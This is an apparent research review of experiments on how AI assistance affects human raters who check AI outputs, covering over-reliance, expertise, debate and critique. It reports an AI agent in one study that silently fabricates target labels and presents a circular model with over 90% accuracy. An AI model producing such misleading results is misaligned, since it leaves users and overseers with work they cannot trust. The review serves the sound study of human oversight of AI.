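The second wave tested whether such an assistant could help anyway. Ten separate groups rated the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's report. Some saw only the search results, or these plus the selected quotations (the evidence). Others saw the overall verdict, with or without the confidence score, or versions that included the reasoning. One group saw two opposing reports, as in a debate.

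On the 280 hardest sentences, the unaided group was right 67.3% of the time. (One chart's caption says 69.3%, but the statistical analysis uses 67.3%, which also fits the separate results for sentences the AI got right and wrong.) Accuracy was 73.3% with search results and evidence, the only display that helped significantly (*p* = .023). With search results alone, it was 68.7%, so the benefit seems to have come from the selected quotations.

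That benefit is only moderately well supported. With nine displays to compare, there was up to a 19% chance that at least one would reach *p* = .023 even if none had any effect. The Evidence display was also not significantly better than most of the others.

Raters' accuracy depended on whether the AI's own verdict was right. The 45% in the table is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

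| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Full report without confidence score | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The full report raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the average benefit was small and non-significant. Evidence helped less when the AI was right, but it did not lower accuracy when the AI was wrong.

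Raters over-relied on the assistant whenever it showed a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score, even though the researchers had warned them that the report could be misleading. On the sentences the AI got wrong, any confidence score raters saw was labelled "low", but they still over-relied on the assistant. A verdict by itself lowered accuracy on these sentences, but not significantly.

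Showing raters only the AI's evidence may be safer than also showing its explanation, because the evidence can still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the AI finds the right page about strawberries but misreads the daily requirement. A rater who sees only the quotation can redo the comparison with that requirement, while one who also sees a confident explanation may not bother.

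Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make raters more careful. Raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. With this bonus on offer, raters were 68.9% accurate unaided and 72.4% accurate with evidence, no longer a significant difference (*p* = .348). The researchers take this as a hint that the assistant is less useful to better raters, but the hint is weak because the benefit with a bonus (3.5 points) and without it (6.0 points) differed by less than one standard error. The bonus raised unaided accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the full report did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

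### The third wave

By the third wave, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 hardest sentences it was 74.1%, about the same as second-wave raters had achieved with evidence.

| What raters saw | Second wave, 280 hardest sentences | Third wave, same sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | Not significantly different from unaided |
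| Full report with confidence score | 69% to 71% (calculated) | 70.0% |

The full report, including its confidence score, now lowered accuracy by about four points (*p* = .004). Without the score, the report had no significant effect, but the results for the two versions were too close to conclude that the score caused the drop.

Raters who saw the full report were about 70% accurate in both waves, while unaided raters improved, so the report became harmful. Anything people had learned about checking facts didn't show in their verdicts when they could see the AI's.

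The third wave showed no significant benefit from evidence, but that doesn't mean the benefit had gone. The *p*-value of .647 comes from majority votes on a somewhat larger set, in which the AI's confidence was 70% or lower. The 95% confidence interval for that set runs from about five points worse than unaided to seven points better, which includes the six-point benefit from the second wave.

In a rough direct comparison of the two waves, based on the published coefficients, the benefit of evidence fell by about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The effect of the full report worsened by between 2.2 and 2.7 standard errors. So the full report's change from neutral to harmful is better supported than the change from helpful to neutral for evidence.

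Improvement between waves also makes the study's headline result harder to interpret. After the second wave, the researchers collected more ratings with evidence and combined them with the AI's confident verdicts, reaching 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when unaided people handled the uncertain sentences. But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the new experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, so practice may have contributed to the higher figure, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. When both groups worked during the third wave, the best results were 90.7% with evidence and 90.4% without.

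### What else changed between the waves?

All three waves drew on the same pool of crowd workers. In the second wave, the researchers spread workers returning from the first evenly across ten groups, and nobody joined more than one group. The third wave drew on the undivided pool again, so some of its unaided raters may have used the assistant earlier and learned from it how to check a sentence. If so, comparing aided raters with unaided ones would miss that benefit.

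Average accuracy could also have risen without any rater learning, if the better raters were more likely to come back. This is a limited problem, because the third-wave raters were more skilled either way. But if that is what happened, the result applies to able raters rather than practised ones.

The 1,918 sentences were the same throughout, but raters are unlikely to have remembered the answers. A first-wave participant rated about 42 sentences. If that person rated 42 randomly chosen sentences in the third wave, only about one would be a repeat, on average.

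A change in the mix of sentences could matter more. Second-wave raters saw only sentences the AI was unsure about, so its verdict was wrong roughly a third of the time, if its confidence scores were accurate. Third-wave raters saw the full set, where it was wrong about an eighth of the time. They had good reason to trust the AI more, but doing so would have misled them on the hardest sentences. On this account, the full report became more harmful because the AI looked more reliable, and practice had little to do with it. A developer who sends people only the uncertain sentences would recreate the conditions of the second wave, where the full report did no overall harm.

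The analysis behind the *p*-value of .004 allowed for similarities between sentences from the same conversation, but not between ratings by the same person. This makes the result look more certain than it is, though probably not by much. If people rated about as many sentences as in the first wave, each rated only about six from the hardest set. Differences between raters would then have to account for more than a fifth of the variation in accuracy to make the result non-significant, and they accounted for far less in the HealthBench physicians' verdicts.

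Including newcomers in the third wave would have resolved much of this uncertainty. If the full report had hurt returning raters but not newcomers who saw the same mix of sentences, the mix couldn't have been the cause.

### Less room to improve, redundancy or misplaced trust?

As raters improve, they make fewer mistakes for an assistant to correct and give more right answers that it could change to wrong ones, so its benefit should shrink. Evidence raised accuracy by 6 points when unaided accuracy was 67.3%. If it made no more than a tenth of right answers wrong, and if it corrected the same share of wrong answers and made the same share of right answers wrong in the third wave, it should have added about 3 to 5 points there. A benefit of that size could easily have gone undetected in the third wave, so the result for evidence needs no further explanation.

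This explanation works less well for the full report. Taken at face value, the figures would require the share of wrong answers the report corrected and the share of right answers it spoiled to add up to roughly 100%, so a rater's final verdict would hardly depend on what they would have decided alone. But raters with the report did better than the AI on these sentences, so they weren't simply copying it. Either the report's effect on raters changed between the waves or chance exaggerated the difference.

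Cognitive load theory would suggest that the assistant's report becomes redundant as raters improve. A rater who has learned to find good sources doesn't need the assistant's, and comparing its report with their own findings takes effort. But the quotations were just as redundant for practised raters as the reasoning was, and they did no detectable harm. The full report was longer, however, so it might have overloaded raters even though a few quotations did not.

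Misplaced trust has the most direct support, because the harm in the second wave occurred on the sentences that the AI got wrong. But trust alone doesn't explain why practised raters were harmed more than beginners, who might be expected to trust a machine more readily. The change in the mix of sentences could explain the difference. Practised raters also had more right answers to give up, which could explain it too. In that case, both misplaced trust and lack of room to improve would have contributed.

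Researchers could test these explanations by comparing raters' accuracy on sentences where the AI is right and sentences where it is wrong. Practised raters who trust the report too much should lose accuracy where the AI is wrong and gain it where the AI is right, while overloaded raters should lose accuracy on both. Researchers could also show the full report but hide its verdicts until the rater has decided, which would remove most of the temptation to defer but leave the same amount to read.

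None of this shows how specialists would respond, because the experiments gave the assistant only to crowd workers. The researchers had screened these workers for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, and "better" here means better at one task after some hours of practice. The workers resemble the contractor who has scored several hundred answers, not the pharmacist on their first day. In the 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, given while the work was under way, Sophie Bridgers described the raters as weaker than the assistant and the assistant as weaker than expert fact-checkers. Bridgers hoped the same methods would also improve experts' ratings.

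### Follow-up studies in 2026

Rishub Jain has since led two more projects with other collaborators. Both tested newer models on a wider range of tasks, but neither compared raters of different skill levels.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used nine sets of questions, including science problems, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the questions where the model was least confident, they showed crowd workers its two most likely answers with brief explanations. The workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong, but the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

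Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but raters who saw wrong suggestions did no better or worse than unaided raters. Unaided accuracy was also very low, so wrong suggestions had little room to reduce it. In the DeepMind study, the full report lowered the accuracy of people who would otherwise have been right most of the time.

The same project tried decomposition. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones on average, answered those it was sure of, and left the rest to the rater. This helped with fact-finding and long texts but not at all with detecting deception. For a conversation in which an AI gave gardening advice, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. An expert in deception who answered every question correctly would have had no advantage over a novice.

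*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related questions. Some raters saw three candidate answers, shown in random order and without confidence scores to discourage deference. Others worked through smaller questions that the model had mostly answered already. A majority vote of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without assistance, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

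Those averages again hid a large change. On questions that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. Assistance made people's mistakes more like the AI's, which is a serious drawback if people are there to catch what the AI misses. However, the researchers ran each condition as a separate study and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall.

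The results also varied with how well people did alone. Of the sets of questions held back for testing, the table shows the two on which unaided raters did worst and the two on which they did best.

| Task | Unaided | Candidate answers | Smaller questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging when groups should be treated differently | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
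| Finding facts | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| Spotting unsafe instructions to a household robot | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% |

Both kinds of help raised accuracy on the first two tasks and lowered it on the last two. Less room to improve would produce this pattern, but the comparison is between tasks rather than raters. The fact-finding result also has a simpler cause, which is that the assistant could not search the web on that task, so its candidate answers were often poor.

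Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without verdicts, as in the DeepMind study, or asking for their own judgement before they see any advice. They also report that their unaided data for one task at first included older ratings, which gave each question about seven votes instead of three. Majority votes become more accurate as voters are added, so the extra votes alone made unaided raters look better than assisted ones. The same mistake could also distort comparisons between waves of ratings. The DeepMind study had 5.5 ratings per sentence in its first wave and about 3.6 in its third, and its researchers warn against comparing majority votes between the two.

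Assistance may affect how skilled raters become. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which students did better while they could use a standard GPT-4 interface but worse once they lost it. If raters who always see the AI's verdict learn less about checking facts, the assistant will look more harmful over time when they are compared with equally experienced raters who work alone, even if its effect on any single judgement stays the same. A developer could detect this by hiding the assistant on a random sample of each rater's items and keeping a small group of raters who never use it.

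## Can assistance harm novices and help experts instead?

As the crowd workers in the DeepMind experiments became more accurate, the AI's full report began to make their judgments worse. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton's theory of technology dominance (1998), from accounting research, predicts almost the opposite. It holds that an expert system most harms novices, who can't tell when it is wrong, and most helps people with about as much expertise as is built into it.

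Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) explain in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* that the theory grew out of a commercial failure. Professional services firms had hoped that programs containing specialists' knowledge would spread it and cut labour costs, but a decade later they had almost completely abandoned the idea.

A novice may make mistakes in finding or interpreting the information such a program needs, and can't judge the recommendation it returns. Suppose a rater has to enter the dose of paracetamol that a chatbot recommended. The chatbot recommended 2,000 mg in one dose, but a crowd worker enters 2,000 mg a day, which is well within the usual daily limit, and the program reports that the dose is safe. A pharmacist would probably enter the dose correctly, and would question the result if they hadn't. Arnold and Sutton call such a program an "electronic colleague", because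 an expert can compare its recommendation with their own judgment, as they would with another specialist's.

The theory applies only if people use the program's advice. It predicts that experts will use the advice when the task is hard, they know the program well, and its reasoning resembles their own.

### Tests in accounting, policing and medicine

*Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision-makers' judgments* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2004) tested a decision aid in insolvency work, which deals with companies that can't pay their debts. As predicted, the aid made novices' judgements more biased and experts' judgements less biased. Experts did have biases to reduce, because an earlier study of 87 insolvency practitioners by the same team, *The effect of experience and complexity on order and recency bias*, found that experience did not stop the order of the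 evidence from swaying their judgements.

This pattern, in which assistance harms novices and helps experts, is the opposite of a full expertise reversal. But less bias doesn't guarantee better decisions, because someone who gives too much weight to the latest evidence can still reach the right conclusion. Another limitation is that Arnold and Sutton were testing their own theory.

Jensen and colleagues (2010), whose study Sutton and colleagues review, got a different result when they asked students and law-enforcement professionals to judge whether people in recorded interviews were lying. Both groups became more accurate with a decision aid. The students relied on it more, as the theory predicts, but the professionals did not benefit more. The professionals often didn't open the explanation when the aid disagreed with them.

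Structure can harm novices even when it doesn't give them a verdict. In Seow (2011), which Sutton and colleagues also review, novices assessed a company's internal controls, the procedures that guard against errors and fraud. One version of a program made them respond to every control on a list. Another gave them a similar list but let them write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Novices who had to respond to every item missed more of the weaknesses that weren't on the list. So a gap in a rubric can harm novices as well as experts, if the novices would have found some of the missing problems on their own.

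Experience seems to offer some protection against faulty assistance. According to Sutton and colleagues, Goddard and colleagues (2014) found that physicians dropped a correct diagnosis in 5.2% of cases when a program hadn't proposed it, and that more experienced physicians were less affected.

In the 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues extend the theory to explain why novices defer. They propose that novices spend their effort on operating the program instead of thinking about the problem, and come to overestimate their knowledge. They also propose that experts who trust a program may stop taking part in its decisions, and after a long enough break may be little better than novices at spotting its errors. At one company they describe, a program did a tax-planning task for a few years, and when it was withdrawn, staff could no longer do the task themselves.

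Sutton and colleagues concede that recent evidence of a benefit to experts is more questionable. They blame programs that don't let experts collaborate in the decision. Unless researchers decide beforehand which programs count as collaborative, they could explain any failure this way.

Some programs help novices. Parkes (2010), in *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, asked 122 people with little or no insolvency experience whether a company should close or keep trading. They decided alone, then again after answering a program's questions about the case. One version of the program added definitions of terms. Another used the user's answers to detailed questions to suggest answers to intermediate ones, such as whether the insolvency practitioner would get paid. These suggestions made novices more likely to get the recommendation experts would have given, and adopting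 it improved their decisions.

Parkes had expected this, reasoning that definitions give novices more to think about, while a suggested answer substitutes for a pattern they haven't learned yet. But the experiment used a single case, and the three experts who had approved the program's reasoning also supplied the correct answer.

The design of an aid may matter too. In two experiments with 193 accounting students in total, *Designing Decision Aids to Promote the Development of Expertise* (2012) found that students' assessments of fraud risk were closer to experts' when the aid organised the problem as experts do. In *Decision-aids for non-expert decision makers* (2020), non-experts recognised that an aid's suggestions were biased and agreed with it less, but didn't adjust for the bias.

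### Deference can raise a novice's accuracy

Suppose an AI rates 80 out of 100 answers correctly, a novice working alone rates 60 correctly, and an expert working alone rates 90 correctly. If both copy the AI, the novice gains 20 points and the expert loses 10. Both changes come from deferring to the AI, the risk described in the theory of technology dominance, even though the result looks like an expertise reversal.

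The novice scores higher on average but does worse on the 20 answers that the AI gets wrong, because they now catch none of its mistakes. Catching those mistakes may be why a developer hired people.

An expert who uses the AI as a check could do better than either of them alone. If the expert keeps their 90 correct verdicts and uses the AI's disagreement to find and correct half of their ten mistakes, they get 95 right. So the two theories can both be right about novices, depending on which answers researchers count, but they conflict over whether experts check the AI or defer to it.

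### Non-experts overseeing a stronger AI

Research on scalable oversight deliberately puts people in the novice's position. The table shows average accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which non-experts used an AI more capable than they were.

| | Specialised exam questions | Questions on a long story, five-minute limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
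| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the AI did better than the AI alone and better than they did without it. The expert figures came from earlier publications, and the experts who answered the story questions had no time limit. No expert used the AI, so the experiment can't show whether it would have helped or hindered them. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the two strongest participants also makes it harder to see cases where the AI fails to help.

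The gain may not have come from skilled questioning of the AI, either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people answering the exam questions were less often right when they exchanged more than one message with the AI. They suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. That strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't, and it leaves the AI's answers unchecked on questions people can't answer themselves.

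Another early approach was to have an AI criticise the work under review. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, such as failing to mention that a story was set in a video game. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in deliberately misleading summaries. Most of the flaws they reported with help came directly from the AI's critiques. Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a more accurate verdict, and the experiment didn't compare people with different levels of skill.

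Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four two-choice questions before and after talking to an AI that had answered three of the four correctly. After talking to it, they were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its original answers.

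Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. On average, they roughly tripled the odds they gave to the AI's answer, while the other half increased them fivefold. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. It also made their stated probabilities slightly less accurate, because they trusted the AI less even though it was right three times out of four.

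In the second experiment, people had time to check the answers. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written. For the Lojban sentences, for instance, the list included looking up the exact meaning of two verbs.

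This list is a kind of decomposition, and it didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. In the first of two waves, the list made people significantly less accurate, by about two points. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Doing the research also made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they found support for some of its claims and took this as support for its conclusion.

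Another ten people researched the questions without any AI and were right 73% of the time, about the same as the others. But their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for people who saw the AI's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved everyone's accuracy towards the AI's own 75%, helping the weakest and holding back the strongest, as an expertise reversal would. However, the group without AI was very small, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

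### When does criticism help a weak judge?

A critic should help most when it knows more than the judge, but the judge still has to understand the criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), with AI models in every role. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debate condition, a copy of the stronger model also examined the solution and said whether it agreed.

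Debate improved the verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and made almost no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said.

One program had to decide whether it could arrange a number of points into a tree with a given total size. The judge accepted the program after trying the sample cases. The critic then pointed out that the total for *n* points is at least 2*n* − 1, so a tree with three points can't have a total of three. The judge worked through this case, saw that the minimum was five, and rejected the program. Following this counterexample didn't require the judge to be able to write a correct program.

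In an unsuccessful pair, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when *n* was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and confidently accepted the program. The judge had checked the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with this one.

These results suggest that criticism helps judges in a middle range. A judge who knows as much as the critic has little to gain, as in research on expertise reversal, and one who can't or won't test the criticism may ignore it or believe it for bad reasons, as the theory of technology dominance predicts. But five pairs of models are too few to establish this pattern, and people may not behave like models. Judges can also benefit without being able to solve most of the problems themselves, as both judges of logic puzzles did from debate, though they solved only 13% and 29%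 of the puzzles on their own.

### Experts who saw an AI's work

Most oversight experiments recruit only non-experts, so they can't show whether assistance affects experts differently. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recruited only experts, 12 people in Taiwan with a degree and some teaching experience. The experts scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could change their own scores.

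Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and eight of the 12 improved. However, nobody rescored the videos without the AI, so some of the gain could come from scoring them a second time. The translators who reviewed their own marks also found many new errors without AI help.

The answer key also favoured the AI, because one researcher set the correct scores after reading the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues based the key on the experts' first scores instead, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's scores, but that isn't evidence of accuracy.

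Dong and colleagues told the experts to verify each of the AI's scores, but had changed some by at least two points to see whether the experts would notice. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of these errors, including 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones, and with 10% of the AI's accurate scores. So they did use their own judgement, but missed more than half of the errors.

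Noticing an error had little effect on whether the experts changed their ratings. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was accurate. If they had used the AI as a check, they should have changed their ratings mostly where its score was accurate and theirs was not. They seem to have erred more by keeping their own ratings than by copying the AI's scores.

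The videos also show how narrow expertise can be. A biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The experts were experienced teachers, but most were probably novices in this part of biology.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Based on how participants rated their own data-science skills, eight were classed as experts and 12 as novices. Everyone used the same AI agent for 30 minutes. The task contained a trap, because the data didn't record who had left. Unless the user intervened, the agent would invent this information from other columns and then "predict" it from the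 same columns, which made its accuracy of over 90% meaningless.

Novices finished more of the task, but experts understood more of what they had produced, scoring 51% on questions about their work compared with 22% for novices. Two experts realised that their model was circular, and no novice did, which fits the claim that novices can't tell when a program is wrong. Expertise made it possible to check the agent's work, but not every expert did so. Three of the eight scored zero for understanding, including one who had handed the work to several AI agents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

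Everyone had the agent for the main task, so Ma and colleagues can't show whether it helped or harmed either group. Their participants also produced work rather than rating it. The experiment is more useful for explaining why experts may look worse with AI under a time limit, since checking took time that others spent finishing. People who understood their work well completed 30% of the task on average, and the rest completed 76%.

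### Can novices learn to judge the AI?

If novices defer because they lack knowledge, training might protect them. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 336 medical trainees in China who were new to reading scans. All attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. Some had an AI's help during the workshop, some while judging the scans, some both times and some not at all. The AI outlined the suspicious area, measured features such as its size and density, and gave a probability of cancer. It was correct on 25 of the 30 scans.

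| AI's help | Accuracy on the 30 scans |
| --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% |
| While judging only | 75.5% |
| Both | 81.3% |

Trainees who had seen the AI's help in the workshop were more accurate when they later worked without it, apparently because they had learned something about the scans, such as which features to look for. He and colleagues argue that novices learn from an AI that shows how features lead to a diagnosis, but not from one that lets them copy an answer. In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, having the AI for the first 15 scans also made them more accurate on the next 15, which they did without it.

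Novices who had the AI only while judging overruled it on about two-thirds of the scans it got wrong. The workshop with the AI didn't raise this share, but it made novices accept correct advice more often, on 84% of scans rather than 77%, which accounts for the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups. Under a much stricter definition of when the AI had diagnosed cancer, the workshop also made novices more likely to overrule the AI's mistakes.

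Even so, trainees without that preparation missed more cancers when they had help while judging. The share they detected fell from about 79% to 71%, although their overall accuracy rose by nearly eight points because they raised fewer false alarms. Trainees who had the AI at both stages showed no such drop in detection. No experienced radiologist took part, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI would have made experts miss cancers too.

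### Aids that direct attention and aids that supply answers

An aid can hinder people by giving them what they already know, according to cognitive load theory, or what they can't check, according to the theory of technology dominance. Which risk applies depends on what the aid provides and who uses it.

An instruction to check the dose directs the rater's attention, which can help a pharmacist who skimmed past the figure but not a crowd worker who doesn't know the safe dose. This may be why the radiotherapy checklist helped physicists spot the error in radiation coverage but helped hardly any residents.

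A label such as "unsafe dose" gives the rater the answer. A correct label helps the crowd worker most, because the pharmacist already knows the answer. But the crowd worker has no reason to doubt a wrong one, while a pharmacist who is still paying attention can reject it.

| What the aid provides | How it can fail novices | How it can fail experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somewhere to look | They can't judge what they find, or look nowhere else | They would have looked there anyway |
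| A fact for comparison | They apply it wrongly | They know it already |
| A verdict | They can't tell when it is wrong | They stop checking, or ignore good advice |

The middle row may suit a mixed group of raters best. A note that the usual maximum single dose is 1,000 mg gives a crowd worker the knowledge they lack but leaves them to compare the two figures, and a pharmacist can read it in a few seconds. The quotations in the DeepMind study were aids of this kind, and they did no detectable harm on sentences the AI got wrong, whereas the full report did. The critic's counterexample about the tree with three points was similar because the judge could test it without trusting the critic.

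This division is still a hypothesis, because none of these experiments gave both novices and experts each type of aid and made some of the aids incorrect. Parkes's results fit it only partly, since novices did best when the program suggested intermediate answers, not when it supplied definitions. Perhaps an intermediate answer is small enough for a novice to check against the facts of the case, unlike a final verdict.

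A single rater may also need different aids for different parts of one answer. A pharmacist who knows every dose may not know whether a cited trial was large enough to support its conclusion. The pharmacist needs only a reminder to check the dose but, like the crowd worker, needs a fact they can check to judge the trial.
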